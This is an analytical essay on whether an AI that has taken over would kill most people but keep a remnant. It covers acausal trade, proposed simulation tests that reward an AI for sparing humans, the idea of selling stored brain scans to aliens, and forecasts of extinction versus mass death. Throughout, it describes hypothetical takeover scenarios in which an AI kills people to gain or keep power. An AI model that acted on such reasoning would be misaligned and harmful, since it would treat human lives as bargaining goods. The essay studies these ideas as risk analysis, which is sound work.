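In the simplest case, the AI's probes spread through space until they meet aliens, some of whom want humans, and the AI sells them whatever it has kept for matter or energy. Soares is sceptical of most reasons for an AI to spare people, but in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* he granted that an AI might plausibly sell stored brain scans to aliens. Another commenter asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, then suggested that there may be many kinds of aliens and only some of them have to be interested.

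Acausal trade is trade between parties that never meet. One interpretation of quantum physics holds that history constantly splits into branches that can never contact each other. If so, humans might build an AI that shares their values in some branches, while an AI takes over in others. The successful humans would work out what sorts of AI they might have built by mistake and set aside some resources for what those AIs want, but only for AIs they predict would spare their own humans. An AI that had taken over would predict this offer and spare people, because it would then get more of what it wants across all the branches. Distant aliens could make the same offer. Christiano thought humans would give up far more than a billionth of a universe to survive, and that the arguments for this sort of cooperation are quite strong when so little is at stake.

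*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) turns the bargain into a test. Humans who one day control much of the universe would run many simulations of civilisations about to build powerful AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. An AI that takes over in a simulation passes if it prevents rival AIs, harms nobody, and rewrites its own code so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves to an AI that has passed and give it ten real planets, while an AI that fails gets, at best, a computer to run on.

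An AI in the real world would not know whether it was being tested in a simulation. If sparing Earth loses it one planet in reality and earns it ten in a simulation, it should spare Earth whenever it puts the chance of being in such a simulation above one in eleven. According to *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021), Rolf Nelson had already promised in 2007 that if humans ever had a friendly AI, it would simulate rogue ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity. Matolcsi offers a reward instead, partly for moral reasons and partly because a clever AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats.

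### Whether anyone would pay

Matolcsi was replying to an essay by Soares, which argued that nothing in the theory of rational choice would make an AI generous to people with nothing to offer it. Soares thought we are in a simulation only to a small degree, if at all, and saw no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans rather than something else. Matolcsi answered that the descendants of a species like ours are the most obvious people to simulate Earth at this moment in its history, and that they would have at least as much reason to do so as an unfriendly AI would.

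Soares raised a stronger objection in the comments, about who could afford to pay. People whose history split from ours recently would most want to save us, but if our branch is failing badly, nearly all of theirs are failing too. People whose history split off long ago may be thriving, but they have a vast number of other doomed worlds to consider. Soares calculated that if humanity was 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, the survivors could spend everything they owned and barely buy the losers a single star. Two to the power of 75 is about 4 × 10²², roughly the number of stars within reach.

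Greenblatt replied that one chance event a few decades ago can decide whether a useful researcher is born, so anyone who thinks a single researcher matters even slightly must put the odds of success far higher than that. This seems right, and Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they could start fifty years ago. He still doubted that people in such distant branches would choose to save us in particular. He also expected rival offers. For instance, an AI elsewhere might offer to make paperclips for this one in exchange for staples.

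Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought that an AI would give humans only a share proportional to their chance of having won, and that this might get them a year rather than a billion years. Wei Dai doubted that the survivors would pay at all once they were safe, and compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that a grown-up would probably keep such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money.

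Soares then conceded part of the argument while he and Matolcsi were trying to agree on the terms of a bet. He accepted that simulators could watch real species in their own territory and test the AIs those species built, and that more than a negligible share of aliens might pay because of such a bargain rather than on a whim. But he thought the scheme amounted to a sale to local aliens. Instead of hiding and giving the AI two stars for leaving its makers one, the aliens could openly buy the makers for one star and give them the other. Soares expected such a future to be "weird rather than nice". It could also leave nobody alive in the meantime, because an AI that expected such a sale would only have to store copies of its makers.

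### What a buyer would want

The commenter under Greenblatt's notes who favoured storing people argued that stored copies would appeal to the most buyers. Some aliens might care about humans but prefer an untouched copy to a population that had developed for millions of years in poor conditions. Others might only be curious. If an AI kept only a living population, it would lose these "Weird Curious Zookeepers", who might have bid up the price, and would be left with a few very specific altruists.

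Greenblatt found it surprising that the highest bidder would want to do something to humans that the humans would consider about as bad as being killed. He expected some buyers to care about what people want, and to pay the AI not to scan anyone who regarded being scanned as death. The commenter agreed that respect for others' boundaries may be unusually common among aliens, but thought it could take many forms. A very advanced mind might respect human choices much as people respect the choices of trees, wishing us well but seeing little point in asking us.

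The AI may not have to choose between the two kinds of buyer, although both sides of the discussion were about which would win. It can sell the same scan to any number of collectors, and it can scan willing people without killing the rest. The altruists would therefore only have to pay more than the AI lost by slowing down to keep everyone alive, even if the zookeepers offered more. The commenter's argument gives an AI a good reason to make scans, but a much weaker reason to let people die.

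Collectors would do little to protect large numbers of people, since they could learn nearly everything from a good sample. A collector might pay more for a complete set, but would still have no reason to insist that anyone in it be awake.

Buyers who only want more humans to exist may not pay at all. Oliver Habryka wrote under Matolcsi's post that he was unsure whether he would rather save humanity in another universe or recreate Earth in his own, which seemed a lot easier. Soares made a similar point about distant allies, who might run a simulated rescue of the dead instead of paying the AI that killed them. This helps Greenblatt's case because, if buyers who are content with new or recreated people can create them themselves, those who still pay an AI to keep people alive should mostly care about the particular people already there.

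| What the buyer wants | What the AI would keep |
|---|---|
| Each existing person's wishes respected | Everyone alive, apart from those who choose to become uploads |
| A free human population that lasts | A remnant |
| Live specimens | A smaller remnant, probably in a zoo |
| Knowledge of humans as they were | An archive of scans, perhaps of a sample |
| More humans or more happiness, anywhere | Nothing, since the buyer can make these at home |

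### Part payment for a remnant

A buyer could also want several of these things to different degrees. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving everyone alone, and fewer in proportion to the number of people it killed. He would still give it two if it permanently left some human population alive and free, or if it killed everyone physically but ran their uploads, provided the uploads really had experiences. If the deductions run evenly from ten planets down to two, the AI loses one planet for each billion people it kills and gets two for sparing the first few thousand.

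A month's delay loses the AI more than ten billion stars, so ten planets would not come close to covering its losses. Matolcsi knows this, and says the simulators should find out how much an AI expects to lose and offer considerably more. He thinks enough people would contribute to raise about a ten-millionth of humanity's future resources. He also points out that delay may lose the AI more than Ord's figure suggests. If other civilisations are expanding towards us from 100 million light years away, a year's delay could lose the AI up to a hundred-millionth of what it would otherwise get, about fifty times Ord's figure.

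Under his discount, the AI would still collect a fifth of the full payment for saving only a remnant, so it might choose not to save everyone. Suppose it could shelter a few thousand people at almost no loss, but would have to pause for 20 months to save everyone, as in the earlier schedule where shelter places double monthly. The pause would lose it about a third of a billionth of its resources. It will save everyone only if the other four-fifths of the payment are worth more than that. The full payment must then be worth at least 0.4 billionths of its resources, after allowing for the chance that nobody ever pays.

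If the buyer offered nothing for a remnant, the AI would save everyone for slightly less, a third of a billionth, and below that it would save no one. Part payment therefore mostly saves a remnant when everyone would otherwise have died, but within a narrow range of prices it leaves only a remnant when the AI would otherwise have saved everyone. A buyer who thought the AI was likely to accept the full offer might do better to offer nothing for a remnant.

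For a ten-millionth of a universe as large as its own, the AI would save everyone if it thought it had at least a one in 250 chance of receiving the payment. If rival civilisations made it lose fifty times as much by delaying, it would need a chance of about one in five.

### Whether sparing a few would look trustworthy

Turchin addresses his message to a future AI and advises it to spend a millionth of its resources on being good to humans, partly because more powerful minds may be watching. He compares the AI's position to Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a driver will rescue a stranded man only if the driver can tell that the man will pay him once they reach town. An AI that treats its makers well when it no longer needs them would show that it is the kind of agent that repays help, and others might then be willing to deal with it.

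*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that other powers would not see it as a betrayal if the AI killed humans. Powerful agents would deal with one another for benefits they can verify, not out of honour, and humans are not clever enough to belong to that group. The AI would also have to weigh any tiny risk that somebody minded against the resources humans hold on Earth, which would be very useful to it early on.

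If anyone did care how the AI had treated its makers, sparing a few thousand would tell them very little. A signal is informative only if an untrustworthy agent would be less willing to send it, and a ruthless AI that expected an audience would readily set aside one small shelter. Pausing for months to save everyone would be better evidence, though a patient AI eager to impress someone might do that too. An observer who knew the history would also know that the AI had killed more than 99.999 per cent of the people who made it possible. The AI could hope that any observers it met would look at the survivors and ask no questions, but simulators would have watched everything it did.

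Turchin suggests a fallback for an AI that kills people anyway, under the heading "Kill us in reversible way". An archive would at least let the AI make amends if it later met someone who objected to the killing.

### Deciding before the buyers appear

Most people would die within the first few years, long before any outside buyer could pay. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, so the AI might not meet them for 50 million years. By then, aliens could buy the people of this century only as scans or revived bodies, unless the AI had made them nearly immortal. The prospect of selling to aliens is therefore a good reason for the AI to keep an archive, but it would protect living people only if the AI predicted at the start that aliens would one day pay for how it had treated everyone.

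The commenter who favoured storage pointed out that the AI would not yet have built its largest computers at that stage, and would be unsure who the buyers were, what they would pay, or whether acausal trade worked at all. *Epistle to the Successor*, another appeal written for an AI, treats such uncertainty as a reason for restraint, since the AI will learn much more later and should keep its options open. But keeping a few thousand people and scanning the rest would preserve most of those options.

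Greenblatt thought an AI would plausibly have the intelligence and computing power for acausal trade before its industry killed anyone, and that the AIs in *AI 2027* probably did. But it might not want to trade. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a game between two copies of the Chinese language model Kimi. Each copy gets one point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it gains two points and the other loses one. The copies do best by always cooperating, but each scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other does. Reinforcement learning on this game moved the model towards causal decision theory, which considers only what an action brings about and ignores what it implies about a copy's choice. An AI that reasoned this way would see no point in rewarding a distant partner's prediction.

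It could still accept Matolcsi's offer, because an AI inside a simulation would cause its own reward by sparing people. This is his main reason for wanting humans to run the simulations rather than rely only on prediction. He concedes that an AI might not take seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation.

He also concedes that no such offer would stop the AI from killing people if that helped it win. The AI would probably not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, he writes, but it might well bomb the United States if that brought it closer to power. An offer of a ten-millionth is worth less to it than even a one in a million improvement in its chances of getting everything. The offer would matter again once the fighting was over. If the war had killed half of humanity, the AI could still get six of Matolcsi's ten planets by leaving the other half alone.

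## How likely people think mass death with survivors is

Hardly anyone has published a probability for an AI killing most people and keeping a few. People usually estimate the chance of extinction or the chance of billions of deaths, so the chance of mass death with survivors has to be found by subtracting the first from the second. This works only if both estimates make the same assumption about whether AI takes over. Some people assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over and estimate what would happen next. Others estimate the chance that AI kills people by some date, without assuming a takeover, which is naturally lower. If someone thinks a takeover has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and that a takeover would have a 10 per cent chance of leading to mass death with survivors, they should put the overall chance of that outcome at 2 per cent.

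### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt of Redwood Research made the most detailed estimate in his 2025 notes on fatalities, which he calls "pretty low-effort". All his figures assume an AI takeover. He starts with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either from kindness or in return for something, and about 20 per cent likely that a slight motive is not enough, for example because the AI is impatient. The chance that the AI has a motive and that it is enough is therefore 68 per cent (0.85 × 0.8), which he rounds to 70.

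He then adjusts for two possibilities. The AI might care far more than slightly, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources. He gives this perhaps a 30 per cent chance, which lowers the chance of the motive falling short from 20 per cent to 15. The AI might also not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people, made up of a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone and a 10 per cent chance of mass death with survivors.

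The 15 per cent for extinction equals the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone. The chance that it has a motive, but too weak a one, is 0.85 × 0.15, or about 13 per cent, which is not far from the remaining 10 per cent. The numbers therefore fit the idea that an indifferent AI kills everyone and an AI with too little care leaves some people alive, though Greenblatt doesn't say he reached them this way.

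In most of that 10 per cent, far more people survive than a few thousand in a shelter. Greenblatt expects expansion to kill about 30 per cent of people on average. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, mass death with survivors for about 7, and milder cases for another 7 or so. Since mass death with survivors has a 10 per cent chance, it must kill about 70 per cent of people on average, leaving 2.4 billion alive. If "a high fraction" means at least half, almost everyone can die in at most four of those ten percentage points, because otherwise the average would be above 70 per cent. His figures therefore imply a chance of about 4 per cent or less that expansion leaves only a small remnant of humanity.

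Greenblatt adds an 8 per cent chance that hostile motives lead to many deaths, including a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If expansion doesn't kill everyone anyway, he guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25 per cent of people on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The chances of extinction from expansion, takeover and hostile motives add up to 24 per cent, or slightly less if they overlap, and he rounds this to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. This adds 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, so he expects about half of humanity to die.

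Those 26 points also set an upper limit on the chance of a remnant. That chance would be 26 per cent only if every death short of extinction happened in a world where almost nobody survived. It must be lower, because Greenblatt expects some of the deaths in milder outcomes, but he doesn't say how the takeover deaths are distributed.

One commenter thought Greenblatt's figure for the takeover was too low, because an AI with enough working robots could start a nuclear war and rebuild afterwards. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion deaths from the initial attacks. The commenter accepted that their information about nuclear winter was out of date. On Greenblatt's estimate, a nuclear war would be unlikely to leave only a few people alive unless the AI kept killing people afterwards.

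Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic. In the comments he put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, at 35 per cent, and the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at 25 per cent. The gap between the two estimates is still 10 points, but he said that much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. If a small zoo or an archive of paused minds counts as effectively like extinction, the 25 per cent now includes some outcomes in which a few people survive.

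He also estimated the two sources of the motive separately. He thought it 35 per cent likely that AIs would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. At Ord's rate, that share would cover a delay of about six months. He thought it 75 per cent likely that trade would provide enough incentive, if the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84 per cent, almost the same as his original 85. But he agreed that they are correlated, since both depend on how common kindness is. The correlation lowers the combined chance, and the conditions on the second figure lower it further, so on these numbers 85 per cent looks a little high.

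### Other estimates that assume a takeover

Greenblatt had given simpler figures in 2023, in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* He thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. That implies a 33 per cent chance of extinction and about a 17 per cent chance that between one person and 80 million survive. The 17 per cent figure is the closest thing to a direct estimate of the prediction, and it is much higher than his 2025 notes suggest for expansion alone.

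He soon revised it. Asked why he was so pessimistic, he said that he felt closer to a third than a half that day. In an edit he put the chance of more than half of people dying at 40 per cent, and of more than 99 per cent dying at 20 per cent. If everyone still died in two-thirds of the cases where more than 99 per cent die, the chance of a small remnant surviving would be about 7 per cent. His edited figures also imply a 20 per cent chance of between 80 million and four billion survivors. His 2025 figure for extinction alone, 25 per cent, is higher than his edited figure for more than 99 per cent dying, but the definitions differ. In 2023 he did not count people as killed if the AI froze their brains and later revived them, or if it let them live out a normal life but then ended humanity.

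In a comment in the same discussion, Christiano put billions of deaths at "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Elsewhere in 2023, he gave matching figures of a 22 per cent chance of takeover and an 11 per cent chance that most humans die because of it. He did not divide the 11 per cent between extinction and mass death with survivors.

A critic of Greenblatt's notes argued in 2026 that outcomes in the middle are unlikely, and compared them to airliner accidents, which mostly kill either nobody or everyone on board. The critic gave a 29 per cent chance to extinction or a tiny number of people being kept in zoo-like conditions, 8 per cent to an AI killing between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and 63 per cent to fewer deaths than that. The critic did not assume a takeover in these estimates, but added that about 89 per cent of people would die if one happened. That is consistent with a 37 per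 cent chance of takeover, if takeover accounts for both of the deadlier outcomes. Extinction or zoo-like survival would then have a 78 per cent chance after a takeover.

The airliner comparison is a reasonable argument against expecting half of humanity to die. It has little bearing on whether an AI would keep a small remnant, because an AI that kept 10,000 people would still have killed nearly everyone. The critic therefore groups the zoo with extinction. No one knows how much of the 78 per cent belongs to the zoo.

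| Estimate, assuming a takeover | Everyone dies | Most people die but some survive |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 33% | 17% with fewer than 80 million left; no figure for more |
| Greenblatt, after his edit | About 13%, if the two-thirds still holds | About 27%, including 7% with fewer than 80 million left |
| Greenblatt, 2025, expansion only | 15% | 10% |
| Greenblatt, later comment, expansion only | 25%, including outcomes much like extinction | 10% |
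| Christiano, 2023 | Part of 50% | The rest of the 50% |
| Critic of Greenblatt, 2026 | 78%, including a small zoo | Part of 22%, which covers death tolls from 1% to 99% |

### Which assumption matters most

A sceptical commenter under Greenblatt's notes put the chance that kindness would save people at about 25 per cent at most, and their own estimate was much lower. They thought even 10 per cent was too high for trade, and said that only doubt about their own reasoning kept them from going below 1 per cent. If we take 25 and 10 per cent as generous versions of this view and treat them as independent, there is about a 33 per cent chance that kindness or trade would save people.

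Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 33 per cent makes extinction far more likely but a remnant less likely. An AI leaves only some people alive if it has a motive to spare them but the motive is too weak or comes too late to save most of them. The next table multiplies the chance that an AI has such a motive by the chance that the motive is inadequate, assuming that an AI with no motive kills everyone and one with an inadequate motive always leaves some survivors.

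| Chance of some motive | Chance that it falls short | Everyone dies | Most die, some survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| 85% | 50% | 15% | 43% |
| 33% | 15% | 67% | 5% |
| 33% | 50% | 67% | 17% |

Most of the public argument is about the first column, which largely determines whether humanity goes extinct. The second column matters at least as much to the chance of mass death with survivors, but people have argued about it far less. Greenblatt's 15 per cent is a single guess that covers impatience, races between AIs and plain neglect. Somebody who thought most AIs would be impatient could accept everything he says about kindness and trade and still conclude that mass death with survivors is the most likely result of a takeover. The table doesn't show whether the survivors would number in the billions or the hundreds.

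### Forecasts that do not assume a takeover

The best-known figures are people's "p(doom)", their probability that AI leads to disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99 per cent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. None of these figures is an estimate of how many people would be left. Amodei's is for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not kill anyone.

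According to RNZ's *Feature interview* (2025), Soares thinks somebody born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. That implies around a 50% or higher chance of dying within about 18 years. But this estimate doesn't distinguish extinction from mass death with survivors, because any one person would almost certainly die whether the AI kept nobody or 10,000 people. Soares thinks it unlikely that humanity will live on in the Solar System at a low level of technology, but he doesn't give a number.

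Large surveys have the same problem. As Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* explains, the research group AI Impacts used a single question to ask AI researchers how likely extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" was. Half answered 5 per cent or more. A respondent who expected everyone to live comfortably under AI rule could have given the same answer as one who expected everyone to die. When 59 people who work on existential risk answered a similar combined question in February 2026, the median was 25 per cent. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment.

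Some individual forecasts separate extinction from survival without power. One forum writer puts extinction at 20 per cent and humans getting a significant share of the reachable universe at 2 per cent, and expects humanity to survive without power in nearly all other cases. A researcher put takeover at 24 per cent and thought many humans would live reasonable lives in about half of those cases. This researcher also left 33 per cent for futures that fit none of the listed categories.

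A forecasting tournament in 2022 came closer to measuring the gap. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, 169 people took part, including 80 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, mainly about short-term political and economic questions. Participants worked in teams and had to write down their reasons. The organisers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and separately for the chance that it would reduce the population below 5,000, which they counted as extinction.

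Hadshar also lists both kinds of figure from the forecasting site Metaculus and from an earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, which asked about a superintelligent AI killing a billion people.

| Forecasters | AI causes mass death by 2100 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament experts | 12% | 3% | 9 points |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1.75 points |
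| Metaculus | 3.99% | 1.9% | 2.1 points |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 5% | 5% | None |

The tournament experts put about three-quarters of their probability of an AI catastrophe on outcomes with at least 5,000 survivors, and the superforecasters put a slightly larger share there. Some teams pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. Respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, by contrast, apparently expected that an AI that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

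These differences are rough, because the difference between two medians may not match anybody's opinion. They also include outcomes in which far more than a remnant survives. A pandemic designed with AI's help would count if it killed one person in nine, even though seven billion people would survive and no AI would have taken over. The threshold of 5,000 survivors also splits the outcomes that fit the prediction into two categories. If an AI kept only 10,000 people alive, that would count as a catastrophe, but keeping only 1,000 would count as extinction, even if the AI looked after them well enough for their descendants to last forever.

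*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question about mass death with a new panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 10 per cent chance if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's summary gives no separate figure for extinction, so we can't tell from the newest expert forecast how likely mass death with survivors is.

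Only *Quick polls on AGI doom*, from December 2025, describes something like the prediction in detail. Its scale of bad outcomes includes an AI keeping about a thousand people in a space station for ever, an AI overheating Earth as it expands but saving about a thousand people in a bunker, who later repopulate the planet, and an AI freezing people until Earth has recovered. But readers chose the mildest outcome they would call doom, not how likely each one was. Of the 21 who answered, about 80 per cent did not count disempowerment as doom. On a separate question about the probability of mass loss of life, the median of 12 answers was 15 per cent. The median for disempowerment without mass death was also 15 per cent.

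One reader objected that the intermediate outcomes on the scale were unstable, because people who are powerless and in the way "just end up dead". The reader also asked whether anyone would give the frozen-humans scenario more than a negligible probability. The poll's creator believed that Yudkowsky and Soares gave decent odds to at least one of the three outcomes because of acausal trade, but could not find where they had said so. The supplement to their book suggests otherwise, since in it they call even a terrarium of happy humans unlikely.

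### How much the numbers are worth

Hinton, who gives such a probability himself, told CNN that anyone who does so is "really just making a wild guess". Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 per cent one day and 33 or 66 the next. Either change is larger than the 10-point gap that Greenblatt's figures leave for mass death with survivors.

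Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of similar events, and the ones that assume a takeover can be tested only if one happens. To try to get round this, the tournament rewarded forecasters for correctly predicting each other's answers. The best fifth of the experts on this measure gave lower risks, 3 per cent for mass death and 0.24 per cent for extinction. But being good at predicting other people's opinions may have little to do with being right about 2100. The superforecasters did better than the experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts among themselves.

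Greenblatt doesn't think the exact figures should change what most people do. He thinks a takeover that kills 25 per cent of people on average calls for much the same response as one that kills 90 per cent. One reader of his notes doubted whether anyone knows enough to give a number at all. Another replied that even the optimistic assumptions left an unacceptable risk. Both seem right if the decision is whether to try to prevent a takeover. The figures are more useful for finding where people disagree. Greenblatt and his sceptical commenter, for example, turned out to differ mostly over how common kindness is among AIs and among the aliens who might reward AIs for sparing humans.

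### Whether "everyone dies" is misleading

The critic who told Soares that most people care more about their families' lives than about the galaxies also said that telling people they will almost certainly die would be "deceptive rhetoric" if the speaker believed it was false. Soares cares more about the galaxies, and the claim helps to alarm people who don't. The critic therefore thought Soares should check it as carefully as a claim that hurt his case. Climate activists, the critic said, likewise should not say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everybody.

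Soares denied misleading anyone. He said that every plausible future he could see for humanity involved something he would call death, even if aliens later restored people from records. He pointed out that most people believe in some kind of afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. He agreed that he should not say humanity will die if he only means that it will be stuck in the Solar System.

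At least one reader had wrongly thought that practically everyone in the field put the probability of extinction after a takeover above 90 per cent. After learning that they didn't, the reader was no longer sure what "p(doom)" meant.

The argument came up again in 2024, over MIRI's public statements. One participant warned that reasonable people would ask whether AIs would really kill literally everyone, and that potential allies would stay away from MIRI if it did not answer the best objections. Another thought most people would see little difference between everyone dying and a few brain scans surviving at the mercy of an AI. A third replied that it depends on the scenario. In their view, an archive on a hard drive is very different from a violent coup after which most people go on living on Earth, and the public would reasonably find the archive more alarming.

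If the AI keeps only a remnant, "everyone dies" is nearly accurate for a listener worried about their own life. With 10,000 survivors out of eight billion, and no reason to expect special treatment, each person has a one in 800,000 chance of surviving. The phrase would be wrong about humanity going extinct, but few people would feel misled by that. It would be much more misleading if Greenblatt is right that about half of humanity survives on average, because about four billion people would then be expected to survive. MIRI's critics therefore have a much better case if an AI would spare billions than if it would keep a few thousand.
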